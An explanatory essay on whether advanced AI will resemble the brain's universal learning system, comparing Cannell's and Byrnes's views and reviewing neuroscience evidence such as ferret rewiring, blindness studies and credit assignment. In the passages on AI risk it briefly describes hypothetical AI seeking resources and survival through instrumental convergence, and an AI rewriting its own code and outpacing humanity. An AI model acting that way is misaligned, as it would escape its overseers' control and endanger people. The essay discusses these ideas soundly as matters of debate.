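# Do brain-like universal learning systems suggest how advanced AI will be built, and what motivates them?

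## The argument and the ideas it needs

Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will resemble the human brain in how it learns, what hardware it runs on and what motivates it. Jacob Cannell, an entrepreneur who writes about neuroscience and machine learning, argued in a series of essays between 2015 and 2023 that the resemblance will be close. He thinks people acquire nearly all their abilities through one general learning system, and that evolution has brought this system close to the best that ordinary physics permits, so engineers who want a comparable machine will end up building something similar. He also holds that one simple drive, roughly to keep one's options open, explains most of what people want and will do the same for such machines.

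Most of this debate has taken place on LessWrong, a discussion site about human rationality, though it draws on published neuroscience and computer science. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, has compared his views with Cannell's there at length. He agrees with much of what Cannell says about learning but disputes much of what he says about motivation. Both are mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

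### The parts of the brain that matter here

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends a brief electrical pulse when their sum is large enough. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes its signal to another. Synapses vary in strength, and the brain stores much of what it learns by changing those strengths. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), Cannell put the human totals at about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses; in *Brain Efficiency* (2022), he used roughly 80 billion and 200 trillion. On either count, the genome, with some 25,000 genes, is far too small to specify each connection.

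The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, and people depend on it for detailed vision, language and planning. The basal ganglia are clusters of neurons deep beneath the cortex that help select which action to take and, on many accounts, which line of thought to pursue. Their main input region, the striatum, is often discussed in research on reward.

The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, regulates hunger, body temperature and other bodily states. Some of its cell groups also organise whole patterns of behaviour, and in rodents researchers have found separate groups for aggression and parenting. The brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing and many reflexes. It also has some crude senses of its own. Its superior colliculus, for example, reacts to movement and face-like shapes before the cortex has finished processing the scene.

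### How artificial networks learn

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function containing adjustable numbers called weights, which do roughly the job of synapse strengths. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. The weights start out random, and the network's output is useless. Training then repeats a short cycle many times over. The computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with a target, and works out a single number, the loss, for the size of the error. It then shifts every weight slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss:

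new weight = old weight − η × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight w changes, and η is a small step size. Programmers write this procedure, called the learning algorithm, but not the skills it produces, which are stored in the finished weights (the trained model).

In self-supervised learning, the target comes from the data itself, so nobody needs to label anything. The computer hides the next word of a text, or part of an image, and trains the network to predict the missing piece. Cannell and Byrnes both think brains learn in a comparable way, by predicting what the senses will deliver next and correcting themselves when the prediction fails.

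Reinforcement learning works from a thinner signal. An agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. Rewards often come late (a chess player learns the result only at the end), so most such systems also learn a value function, an estimate V of the reward still to come from a given situation. A common method, temporal-difference learning, corrects the estimate after each step by the error

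δ = r + γV(next situation) − V(present situation)

where r is the reward just received and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts what lies further off. If things turn out better than the agent's estimate, δ is positive and the estimate goes up. An essay on Byrnes's work in the magazine Asterisk recalls one reason why neuroscientists took an interest: the responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel this error.

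The reward function computes r, and a programmer can define it in any way. In an animal, its terms are the innate drives, such as pain being bad or food being good when the animal is hungry. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, which introduces Byrnes's revision of a series he first published in 2022, illustrates how much depends on this function. If the reward of MuZero, a game-playing program, is set to zero in every situation, the program will produce random moves forever, however good its learning algorithm is, because no move earns more reward than any other.

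### Reward and learned goals

Reward is a signal that changes a system during training. The system's goals are whatever it steers towards once trained, including in situations that never came up in training. So "engineers trained this system on reward R" and "this system wants R" are different claims, though they are easy to confuse.

People can learn preferences that go well beyond anything in their original reward. Cannell describes infants as starting with basic taste detectors and a very simple scheme of what tastes good. Years of feedback from digestion and general health refine it, and many adults end up liking coffee and beer, even though the original scheme counted bitterness against these drinks. Byrnes says he likes having money because he has used it to get other things he likes, and he sees no need to assume an innate drive towards it.

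The brain's rewards also differ from what natural selection favours. Selection favours genes that leave copies, but a reward for leaving copies would come decades too late to teach a child anything, so evolution supplied more immediate rewards such as warmth, food and play. Three things are therefore separate in humans: what selection favoured, what the brain's built-in reward function rewards, and what the person comes to care about. Arguments from human motives to machine motives often depend on which of the three the writer means.

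In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), Byrnes suggests that running one brain-like reinforcement learning algorithm with 1,000 different reward functions could produce models with 1,000 wildly different sets of desires. An observer might not notice the differences for a while because of instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different final goals to seek similar means, such as resources, knowledge and survival. This is Byrnes's judgement about how such algorithms behave, and he does not present it as an experimental result. The coffee drinker example is enough to support the weaker claim that a learned goal can differ from the reward that shaped it.

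### The four claims

Cannell's case comes down to four claims, which he defended in different essays over about seven years:

1. People learn most of their abilities with one general system, which starts with few innate objectives.
2. The brain is near the practical limits of efficiency.
3. Advanced AI will therefore be brain-like.
4. Its motives, like ours, reduce largely to a few simple objectives.

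Cannell calls the first of these the universal learning hypothesis. He argues that the genome supplies the learning machinery, the rewards, a rough wiring plan and a small stock of simple circuits, and that experience supplies nearly everything else. He uses the term "universal learning machine" for any system that combines a weak prior (the assumptions it starts with), an initial utility function and a general learning algorithm. He says the adult mind is 99.999% cultural construct, measured as information, but shows no calculation for the figure.

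Cannell argues against the evolved modularity hypothesis, championed by evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. A passage he quotes from that school describes the mind as "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs", with separate programs for tasks such as recognising faces, choosing mates and watching for predators. Byrnes applies each hypothesis to a different part of the brain. He treats the cortex, striatum and cerebellum as a learning subsystem that starts more or less empty, and the hypothalamus and brainstem as a steering subsystem full of specific evolved parts. Cannell also accepts that some rewards are innate, but Byrnes expects more of them, and the two disagree about how much the details matter.

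Cannell's efficiency claim is that the brain does about as well as any conventional learning machine could on 10 watts of power, within the size that cooling allows and with a lifetime's experience of about 10 billion steps. "Conventional" excludes quantum computers, as well as reversible computers, which avoid the heat cost of erasing information. The claim is about tasks that mattered to evolution, such as vision, and he concedes that the brain is probably inefficient at multiplying large numbers. When he repeated the claim in 2023, a LessWrong writer using the name DaemonicSigil replied within hours. In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), DaemonicSigil complained that Cannell was using the prestige of thermodynamics to support what were really arguments about engineering difficulty.

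Cannell moves directly from efficiency to the design of AI. If brains are "ultra-efficient", he writes, they are what economically efficient intelligence looks like under the laws of physics, and AGI "necessarily becomes neuromorphic or brain-like".

The claim about motives rests on empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. Klyubin and colleagues proposed the idea in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005). In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Cannell derives curiosity, the pursuit of status and even fun from empowerment. He makes exceptions for sexual attraction and for the empathy, love and altruism that bind people to family and allies. These are large exceptions for a theory of what people want, so the claim is only that empowerment largely explains motives.

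Cannell uses much of this to argue against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity by default. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) attributes to him the assumptions that the brain is inefficient hardware, that the mind is badly organised software, that engineers could vastly improve both, and that human minds occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds. Together, these suggest that an AI could rewrite its own code, pull far ahead of people within days or hours, and share none of their values. A follow-up, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), addresses this scenario of sudden growth, known as "foom". Cannell answers that little room for improvement remains on ordinary hardware, and that networks trained on human writing will think in recognisably human ways.

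Several readers argued that Yudkowsky's conclusion doesn't depend on the assumptions Cannell attributes to him. One pointed out that a superintelligence could just build a brain the size of a factory. Cannell also doesn't think AI is safe. He expects machines to surpass people, and if humanity dies out because of them, he thinks the most likely cause is slow economic competition.

### Where the chain can break

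A brain could learn nearly everything from experience and still waste energy, just as the same training program can run on an efficient chip or an inefficient one. Universal learning is therefore compatible with Yudkowsky's estimate, in a passage Cannell quotes, that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows. Cannell does connect learning to efficiency by arguing that because the cortex is a general learner, evidence of efficient circuits in vision, the best understood case, is also evidence of efficient circuits elsewhere in the cortex. This argument supports efficient circuit layout much more than efficient energy use.

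Even if the brain is efficient, it may not be the only efficient design. Byrnes takes no strong view on whether brains are near the limits of efficiency, and asks why a very different algorithm couldn't get equally close. Cannell's critics add that AI companies can buy more electricity, so a machine might use far more energy than a brain and still be worth building. Both objections are to what Cannell infers from the efficiency figures, not to the figures themselves.

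In 2015 Cannell argued for brain-like AI directly from the learning hypothesis, without relying on efficiency. If the brain is a pure universal learner, he argued, its general plan is the natural one to copy, and the alternative is to engineer every mental faculty by hand. He called the pure learner an extreme case, since any practical system needs some useful starting assumptions. Byrnes also expects the successful approaches to AGI to be broadly brain-like, for reasons unrelated to thermodynamics. Refuting the second claim would therefore weaken the case for the third but not defeat it.

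Brain-like AI might also have motives nothing like ours. A developer could copy the brain's learning algorithm but replace hunger and pain with a reward for making paperclips. A perfect theory of human motives would not prevent this, since it describes the reward function that people happen to have. Cannell answers that almost any long-term goal leads an intelligent agent to seek empowerment. Even if he is right, the agent may seek empowerment for itself or for the people around it, and Cannell himself treats that as the difference between a dangerous machine and a benevolent one.

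### Four meanings of "brain-like"

Much of the disagreement over the third claim comes from the word "brain-like", which writers use in at least four senses.

In one sense, "brain-like" describes the learning method, which includes adjustable connections, prediction of sensory input, reinforcement learning, and perhaps some version of the brain's division of labour between cortex and basal ganglia. Byrnes usually uses the term this way. He expects developers to converge on something like the brain's learning algorithm, but allows that the trained models it produces could vary enormously. Cannell thinks today's deep learning is closer to the brain's method than Byrnes does.

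A system could instead resemble the brain in its reward structure, with a component that functions like the hypothalamus and brainstem and a set of human-like drives. Copying the brain's learning method does not reproduce this structure. Someone has to write the drives, and Byrnes considers what to write an unsolved technical problem.

"Brain-like" hardware usually means neuromorphic chips, which store and process information in the same place, as a synapse does. Ordinary processors spend much of their energy moving data to and from memory. The energy argument applies most directly to this sense of "brain-like", yet Cannell and Byrnes agree that the first AGIs will probably run on conventional chips such as graphics processors, with neuromorphic hardware arriving later.

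The last sense is upbringing, the experience that shapes a mind. Cannell gave it so much weight in his 2015 essay that he claimed the data is all that matters in the end, and he proposed raising AIs in simulated worlds. By 2023 he was saying that training language models on internet text partly copies human minds, and he cited the models' human-like biases and trouble with multiplication as signs of this.

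A language model of that kind has had something like a human upbringing and shares part of the brain's learning method. But its hardware is very different from a brain, and it has nothing that corresponds to hunger or pain. Byrnes worries more about a system that does not yet exist, which would have the full learning power of a human cortex and a reward function that no animal has ever had.

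## How a universal learning system would work in the brain

Cannell's universal learning machine starts with a prior that favours some internal models over others, a utility function that scores how well things are going, and an algorithm that revises the current model. *Model* and *program* mean much the same thing here, because a model that also chooses actions is in effect a program.

Once the machine is running, sensory signals stream in, motor commands stream out, and a learned internal program turns one into the other. At each moment the learning algorithm takes in the newest observation and spends a little computation on shifting its bets among possible programs. The familiar form of this is Bayesian updating:

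P(program | observations) ∝ P(observations | program) × P(program)

The last term is the prior. A program gains weight when it correctly predicts sensory input. Cannell adds that its weight should also rise with its expected utility, but he gives no formula for this and calls his description "intentionally vague" so that it covers many designs. The machine continually revises its program and can also revise how it learns.

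A universal learning machine would start with a small amount of code for learning and a huge store of random noise. Cannell expects the prior to be tiny, in bits, compared with the model the machine eventually learns. He admits that innate abilities could always be built into the prior, so the hypothesis is definite only if the prior is small.

This vagueness makes the comparison between the brain and future AI less informative. In a reply to readers of *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Cannell said his model would also cover any practical AGI. If that is true by definition, calling both the brain and a future AI "universal learners" can't show that they will be alike in other ways. Any closer resemblance has to come from the details of how they learn.

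### What "universal" promises

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, and it can compute anything computable given enough time and memory. Cannell's machine can compute the same things but nothing new, since a Turing machine can also run a learning algorithm. He calls his machine more powerful because it programs itself, but its actual advantage is that nobody has to write the finished program.

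A small universal learner is in theory as general as one the size of a planet, though size and speed matter a great deal in practice. Cannell notes that an old Intel 486 processor might be too slow to compute some function within our lifetimes but would still be a general-purpose computer. By the same reasoning, he says, finding things that people can't learn in practice would not refute his hypothesis. Since this means a good deal of evidence can't count against the hypothesis, it is more useful to ask how much a brain can learn in one lifetime from the data it gets.

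Cannell also compares his machine with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. *The Foundations of Deep Learning with a Path Towards General Intelligence* (Özkural, 2018) describes AIXI as combining Solomonoff induction with a rule for choosing the actions with the highest expected total reward. Solomonoff induction makes predictions by considering every possible program and giving exponentially more weight to shorter ones. If a program of ℓ bits gets weight 2^−ℓ, making it ten bits longer divides its weight by 1,024.

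AIXI is optimal, but no computer can run it, and the computation that Solomonoff induction needs grows exponentially with the length of the program in the worst case. Cannell accepts AIXI as one way to formalise his idea, but calls it "as dumb as a rock in any practical sense". Özkural also cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no general learning algorithm is effective on all problems, though he notes that some AGI theorists disagree. The theorem is a reason to give any practical learner some starting assumptions, which Cannell allows. One might be that neighbouring points in an image usually belong to the same object. A universal learner can in principle learn a wide range of things, but it may learn slowly or need a lot of data.

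### Cortex and hippocampus

Cannell's argument that the brain has a small prior starts with the genome. Genes can specify every connection in an animal with a thousand neurons or fewer, but in a larger brain they specify modules, and growth repeats a simple pattern inside each one. The human primary visual cortex has about 200 million neurons, but on this view it needs no more genetic instruction than a much smaller module.

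In the 1970s, the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the cortex is more or less a single arrangement of neurons, repeated many times. Byrnes reports in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* that people count either 2 million "columns" or 200 million "minicolumns" in the human cortex. The proposal is surprising because different areas of the cortex handle tasks as different as vision, language and movement. If the areas share a design, the differences between them must come largely from their inputs and training. As evidence, Cannell cites rewiring experiments in which auditory cortex that received signals from the eyes came to process vision.

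Byrnes knows of nobody who believes the cortex is literally uniform. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, a post revised in January 2026, he notes that most of the cortex has three to six layers, that primate visual cortex has more, and that cell shapes and wiring vary from area to area. He compares these differences to different settings of one algorithm. His best argument is that the three-layer type gradually changes into the six-layer type. He says two unrelated algorithms could hardly do this, because the intermediate versions would be useless. This is suggestive, but he is inferring the algorithm from the anatomy, and two patches of tissue could look similar and still follow different learning rules.

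Byrnes's central claim doesn't require the cortex to use the same learning algorithm throughout. He says that a cortex with 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms would still count as learning from scratch if it started out useless and became useful through experience. Similarly, Cannell told one reader that different modules probably use different learning rules, and that what matters is that they all learn.

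In Cannell's scheme, the hippocampus, a structure on the inner side of each temporal lobe, sits at the top of the sensory hierarchy and works somewhat like a database. It receives compressed descriptions of scenes, including where things are and which way the head is pointing, and stores them for a medium length of time. It can later restore a whole memory from part of it. Recall and imagination run the process in reverse, expanding a compact description into a full scene in the same areas of cortex that first processed it. The hippocampus can also slowly train the cortex on what it has stored. Byrnes explains his view of the whole cortex by analogy with the hippocampus, which, as a memory system, doesn't help an animal until it has stored some memories.

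### The basal ganglia as a router

A set of trained modules can't do much unless something directs information between them. To read a word aloud, for example, the brain has to send information from visual areas to language areas and then to the areas that control speech. Cannell proposes that the basal ganglia direct this flow. They are widely thought to select actions, and he argues that a system able to choose between movements could also choose between tasks or destinations for a signal. A series of such choices would work like a short program, which is why he compares the basal ganglia to a computer's central processor.

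His simplified model gives every possible connection between modules a gate, which multiplies the signal passing through it:

input to module i = Σⱼ gᵢⱼ xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the output of module j, and gᵢⱼ is close to 1 when the gate from j to i is open and close to 0 when it is shut. With N modules there are N² gates, or 10,000 for 100 modules. If the controller has one unit per gate and every unit connects to every other, it needs N² × N² = N⁴ connections, or 100 million for 100 modules and a trillion for 1,000. Cannell puts the practical limit for full wiring at about 100 modules. If each unit instead took input from only 100 others, the 100-module controller would need a million connections.

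The calculation estimates what such a router would require, but it is not evidence that the brain contains one. Cannell is unsure whether the basal ganglia route signals in this N-by-N way or use a simpler scheme, and he doubts that they control the whole cortex at the same level of detail. He notes that engineers had already used multiplying gates with great success in LSTM (long short-term memory) networks, where the gates control what a memory cell takes in and keeps.

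### Learning without backpropagation

All of this assumes that the brain can find the right synapses to change. Neuroscientists call this the credit assignment problem, and they still don't know how the brain solves it. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) compares it to working out which moves in a chess game contributed most to the result. The brain has to do something similar for trillions of synapses, many of them several steps away from any muscle.

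Artificial networks solve the problem with backpropagation, which starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers. It computes each neuron's share of the blame, e, from the blame of the neurons it feeds:

eⱼ = f′(aⱼ) × Σₖ wₖⱼ eₖ

The weight wₖⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron k, and f′(aⱼ) measures how sharply neuron j's output responds to a small change in its input. The weight of each connection into neuron j then changes in proportion to eⱼ and to the activity arriving through that connection.

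Backpropagation would be difficult for the brain to implement because the formula reuses the forward weights in the backward pass. Synapses mostly carry signals in one direction, so the brain would need a second set of connections whose strengths exactly matched the first. According to *Structural Plasticity as Active Inference* (2025), no known biological mechanism could ensure such perfect symmetry. Backpropagation also has to store the network's activity while it waits for the forward pass to finish.

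Cannell accepted in 2015 that backpropagation was biologically implausible and favored an alternative, target propagation. Suppose a network labels a picture "dog" when the right answer is "cat". Target propagation uses a learned, approximate inverse of the top layer to estimate what activity in the layer below would have produced "cat". It repeats this down through the network to give each layer a target, and each layer adjusts its synapses to bring its activity closer to that target. The method doesn't need mirrored weights. A reader objected that target propagation was highly speculative and hadn't worked well in artificial networks. Cannell replied that there were good reasons to suspect the brain does something like it, but conceded that it "isn't the full picture yet".

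More than a decade later, that concession still holds. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey of learning methods, concludes that no alternative yet matches backpropagation's combination of scale, generality and fit with existing hardware. Target propagation is competitive on small image collections but falls substantially behind on ImageNet, a much larger one. Its biological plausibility is also disputed. *Biologically Plausible Learning via Bidirectional Spike-Based Distillation* (2025) objects that each layer must send two different kinds of signal at different times, and that later versions performed better without becoming much more plausible.

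One newer variant avoids part of this objection by using the shape of real neurons. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* describes "dendritic target propagation", in which each model neuron has a cell body and a separate dendrite, the branch that receives signals. Feedback from higher areas excites the dendrite, nearby cells inhibit it, and the difference serves as a local error signal. The model shows that a network under strict biological constraints can assign credit across several layers, but not that the cortex works this way.

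The most direct evidence comes from mice. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained six mice to turn a striped pattern on a screen using only their brain activity. The researchers chose two groups of four or five neurons in one area of cortex. When the first group was more active relative to the second, the stripes turned towards a target angle that earned a reward. Experimenters normally can't tell which neurons help an animal perform a task, but here they knew because they had set the rule.

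The researchers compared activity in the cell bodies with activity in the far dendrites, where feedback from other areas is thought to arrive. In the helpful neurons, dendritic signals were stronger relative to the cell body when the stripes moved towards the target than when they moved away. The opposing neurons showed the reverse pattern, and this held in all six mice. A single broadcast signal would have affected both groups in the same way. Mark Harnett, who led the work, told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that learning from dopamine-like signals alone is inefficient because every neuron gets the same message. When the team suppressed the dendritic signals by activating inhibitory cells, the mice failed to learn the task properly.

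The experiment, published in *Nature* in February 2026, is good evidence that cortical neurons receive individual error signals. It doesn't settle which algorithm uses them, since backpropagation and target propagation both need such signals. The signals also tracked how fast the error was changing, whereas classical backpropagation uses the error itself. Francioni and colleagues leave open whether the signals change synapses or only reflect computation in the moment. The chosen neurons controlled the stripes directly, but credit assignment is hardest for neurons much further from the result. Another mouse study, *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, examined dendrites while mice corrected mistaken licks, and describes the nature of any credit calculation there as still unclear.

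Cannell treated the missing mechanism as a test of the wider argument. He wrote that if brains can improve their circuits only in constrained, local ways, most of the mind's complexity must be innate. Individual error signals in one area make such a limit less likely, but they don't show that the brain can coordinate learning across many areas at once.

### Byrnes's version

Byrnes organises the same machinery around how a brain decides what to do. In the language of reinforcement learning, his account is "actor-critic" and "model-based". An actor proposes what to do, a critic estimates how good it would be, and a learned model of the world lets the system consider consequences in advance. The cortex roughly combines the actor and the model, and the striatum is the critic. Suppose a hungry person at a desk thinks of walking to a bakery:

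1. The cortex generates the thought. What the person sees and already knows limits the options: they can imagine standing at the counter, but they can't believe they are there.
2. Circuits in the striatum and related areas, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them, each predict one result of the thought, such as a sweet taste. One of them estimates how good the thought is overall, which Byrnes calls its valence.
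3. The hypothalamus and brainstem combine these predictions with their own information about hunger, pain and so on. They can accept the striatum's estimate of valence or override it.
4. If the valence is high, the thought persists and begins to control the muscles. If it is low, the cortex drops the thought and generates another.
5. The predictors adjust to what actually happens, and the cortex becomes more likely to produce thoughts with high valence. It also improves its model by predicting what the senses will deliver.

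The predictions in step 2 solve a problem that any learning brain would have. Genes can't connect a hunger circuit directly to the idea of a bakery, because nothing determines in advance which neurons will represent bakeries. A circuit that predicts sweetness can learn which patterns in the cortex tend to come before a sweet taste. Its output then has a fixed meaning that innate circuits can use.

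Byrnes also thinks that brains often compare options one after another. Thoughts of going to the bakery and of staying at the desk would need many of the same neurons, so the cortex can't fully hold both at once. He cites recordings from the hippocampus of rats at a fork in a maze, which suggest that the animals imagine one route and then the other. He presents the overall scheme as his own current belief, not a consensus among neuroscientists, and warns that the brain doesn't exactly fit textbook reinforcement learning.

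Byrnes and Cannell both expect the cortex, striatum, cerebellum and thalamus each to be fairly uniform, and both attribute most innate behaviour to the older structures beneath the cortex. Cannell emphasises the role of the basal ganglia in routing, while Byrnes emphasises their role in evaluation. The two accounts are compatible, because routing requires some basis for choosing which gates to open, and Cannell says that the basal ganglia must also carry out reinforcement learning.

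They disagree more about what guides the learner. In *Two subsystems*, also revised in January 2026, Byrnes suggests that human and squirrel cortex could run vaguely similar algorithms yet learn very different behaviour, because the human brainstem rewards social status and the squirrel's rewards burying nuts. He calls the example oversimplified, but it shows how strongly he expects innate rewards to shape behaviour. Cannell, by contrast, thinks children learn to seek status because it gives them more control over their surroundings.

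Byrnes sees differences between today's deep learning and the brain's method, but he declines to list them because he thinks the details would do more to help people build AGI than to make it safe.

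## Evidence that abilities are learned, and evidence that they are built in

If the universal learning hypothesis is right, the function of a patch of cortex depends on the signals it receives, so different signals early in life should give it a different function. If the evolved modularity hypothesis is right, the patch relies on innate circuits specialised for one task and should do little of use with the wrong signals. For a century, anatomists have also found areas with the same functions in the same places across brains, which Cannell concedes in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* "seems to strongly favor" innate modules.

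Both predictions concern whether regions can take over each other's functions. Evidence that regions can't do this would count against a uniform cortex, but it wouldn't show that the abilities are innate, because an ability could be learned even if only one region were able to learn it.

### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

A ferret is born before its thalamus, which relays sensory signals, has connected to the cortex, so researchers can reroute signals from the eyes. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes the surgery. The surgeon destroys the upper layers of the superior colliculus, where many fibres from the eye normally end, and cuts the tract that carries sound signals to the auditory thalamus. Fibres from the eye then grow into the auditory thalamus, which passes their signals to the auditory cortex.

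Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, showed striped patterns to four ferrets rewired in this way. In ordinary visual cortex, each neuron responds best to stripes at a particular angle, and neurons with the same preference sit together in patches that meet at points called pinwheels. The rewired auditory cortex developed both patches and pinwheels, and its neurons were as sharply tuned as those in the visual cortex of ordinary ferrets. The same imaging method detected no visual signal in the auditory cortex of two ordinary ferrets.

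The new map was cruder. It had 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in visual cortex, and its patches were larger and less regular. Connections within the cortex had also changed. When Sharma and colleagues injected a tracer at one point, it labelled about 12 patches of connected cells in both rewired and visual cortex, but only about 4 in normal auditory cortex.

The same laboratory then tested whether the animals could see with this tissue. The researchers taught ferrets to respond one way to sounds and another way to lights, then showed them lights in a part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway covered. The ferrets responded as they did to other lights. They still did so after the researchers destroyed the normal visual relay in the thalamus, but they stopped noticing the lights after the researchers also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. They could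 also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though their acuity was below normal. In earlier recordings, neurons in rewired cortex had responded more weakly and slowly than those in visual cortex, and to larger areas of the scene.

Cannell concludes that auditory cortex can become visual cortex "just by receiving visual data", and suggests that crude surgery might explain the ferrets' poorer vision. Auditory cortex could also be less suited to images, and these experiments can't separate the two explanations. One of his readers objected that the ferrets' original visual areas remained and might have been processing the visual input. The lesions make that unlikely, and hamsters that had lost the normal route to visual cortex could also perform visually guided tasks with surgically rerouted connections.

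Makin and Krakauer (2023) interpret the ferret results more cautiously in *Against cortical reorganisation*. Primary auditory and visual cortex have much the same basic design. Both receive signals from the thalamus in the same layer, amplify them through local loops and sharpen them by inhibiting neighbouring cells. The auditory cortex may therefore have applied its usual operation to an unusual input, as the original experimenters also suggested. Nobody knows whether the result would be the same if the eyes fed into prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and reasoning.

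This explanation is closer to Cannell's view than the paper's title suggests. He thinks cortical modules can process many kinds of data because they were general-purpose from the start. Two primary sensory areas that process any input the same way are a modest example of that, but the ferret experiments can't show that the rest of the cortex is equally general.

### Blind readers, echolocators and the tongue

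In people blind from birth, parts of the cortex that normally serve vision become active when they read Braille or listen to complex sounds. In one experiment, briefly disturbing this activity with magnetic pulses over the back of the head doubled blind readers' errors compared with pulses into the air. Bedny (2017), in *Evidence from Blindness for a Cognitively Pluripotent Cortex*, argued that these areas also take on language and mathematics, and that their activity depends on the grammar of spoken sentences and the difficulty of equations. Since neither has much in common with vision, she inferred that the cortex is highly flexible during development.

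Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes. Lore Thaler and colleagues (2011), in *Neural Correlates of Natural Human Echolocation in Early and Late Blind Echolocation Experts*, scanned two men with this skill while they listened to recordings of clicks. When the recordings included echoes, activity rose in the men's visual cortex but not in their auditory cortex. Cannell relies heavily on this study to argue that the brain can coordinate learning across distant regions, because echolocation requires precise timing between movement and hearing, which he says simple local learning rules could not achieve.

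Echolocation is a learned skill, and sighted people can learn it too. In a 2024 study led by Liam Norman, Thaler's group gave 12 blind and 14 sighted adults ten weeks of echolocation training. Across the two groups combined, primary visual cortex became more responsive to echoes. This makes it hard to regard the area as purely visual, and suggests that signals from hearing can reach it even in people who have always had normal sight.

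Cannell's other example is sensory substitution, in which a device turns information from one sense into signals for another. A tongue display, for instance, turns an image into a pattern of weak electrical pulses on the tongue. Cannell cites a 2009 study by Nicolas Vuillerme and colleagues as evidence that people can learn to use feedback delivered this way. In *Cross-modal plasticity revealed by electrotactile stimulation of the tongue in the congenitally blind*, Maurice Ptito and colleagues (2005) found that after a week of training, the device activated visual cortex in blind volunteers but not in sighted ones with the same training. A week is a short time to grow long connections across the brain, so the signals probably travelled along existing ones.

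### New functions or existing ones

Makin and Krakauer say a brain region has reorganised only if it receives a new input, performs a computation it doesn't perform in an ordinary brain, and contributes to behaviour as a result. They re-examined the best-known cases and concluded that none of them, even those early in life, required reorganisation in this sense. They think injury or deprivation strengthens existing connections and abilities.

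Makin and Krakauer point out that most of the unusual activity in blind people is in higher visual areas, some of which also respond to touch and sound in sighted people. The "visual" word area, for example, was also active in sighted volunteers who learned to read Braille with their fingers. The higher areas also seem to respond to the same kinds of things in blind people as in sighted people. One that responds to pictures of bodies in sighted people responds in blind people when they feel a model of a hand. Makin and Krakauer also doubt the Braille experiment, because pulses over visual cortex disrupted reading more than pulses over the area that handles touch from the reading hand. Visual cortex is unlikely to matter more for touch than touch cortex does, and the effects of such pulses can spread to other regions.

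Deaf cats provide firmer evidence, because researchers can switch off a brain region by cooling it. Three deaf cats did better than three hearing cats at locating lights far to the side and at detecting motion. Cooling an area that normally locates sounds removed the deaf cats' advantage in locating lights, but left them as good as hearing cats. In a second study of three cats deafened soon after birth, cooling another sound-locating area on one side almost abolished their responses to lights on the opposite side. Cooling primary auditory cortex didn't affect vision in either study, but cooling a visual area abolished performance in both deaf and hearing cats. The auditory areas had begun to process lights, but they were still working out locations, and they relied on visual cortex for vision.

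Practice may explain some of the skills that people attribute to brain reorganisation. In one study, blind people's advantage over sighted people on a touch task disappeared after both groups trained for up to four days, although the researchers reported no direct statistical test of whether the sighted group improved more. *A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition* (2024) also connects changes in blind people's brains to skills they acquire from infancy, such as recognising a parent by the sound of footsteps.

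In *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept Makin and Krakauer's criteria as a reasonable test of reorganisation in the strict sense, but doubt that stronger existing inputs can explain all the evidence. In people born blind, visual cortex responds more to sentences with complicated grammar, and those who show more activity do better on grammatical tasks. Its response to arithmetic also varies with difficulty. It is hard to see why grammar would matter if the only change were stronger input from touch and hearing.

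This reply would be weaker if sighted people's visual cortex also processed language. An earlier study found that spoken words activated parts of it, but *Neural representation of nouns and verbs in congenitally blind and sighted individuals* (2025) reports a marked fall in activity. The tasks differed, though, with volunteers attending to the words' meaning in the earlier study and to their grammatical form in the later one. So it isn't yet clear whether blindness gives visual cortex an ability that it lacks in sighted people.

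### What infants and recovered sight add

Most studies compare blind adults with sighted adults and treat the sighted brain as the starting point. Tian, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks*, tested that assumption using scans of 475 infants about two weeks old, 50 blindfolded sighted adults and 30 blind adults. They measured which brain regions' activity rose and fell together while people were at rest. In sighted adults, activity in visual areas was more strongly correlated with activity in areas for hearing, touch and movement than with activity in prefrontal cortex. In blind adults, the correlation with prefrontal cortex was stronger.

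The infants' secondary visual areas, which process the output of primary visual cortex, looked more like those of the blind adults. Their pattern of connections correlated at 0.72 with the blind adults' pattern and at 0.52 with the sighted adults'. The infants' primary visual cortex fell between the two adult groups. Some babies were born early and had several extra weeks of sight before their scans, but this made no measurable difference, so if vision produces the sighted adults' pattern, it must take longer than a few weeks.

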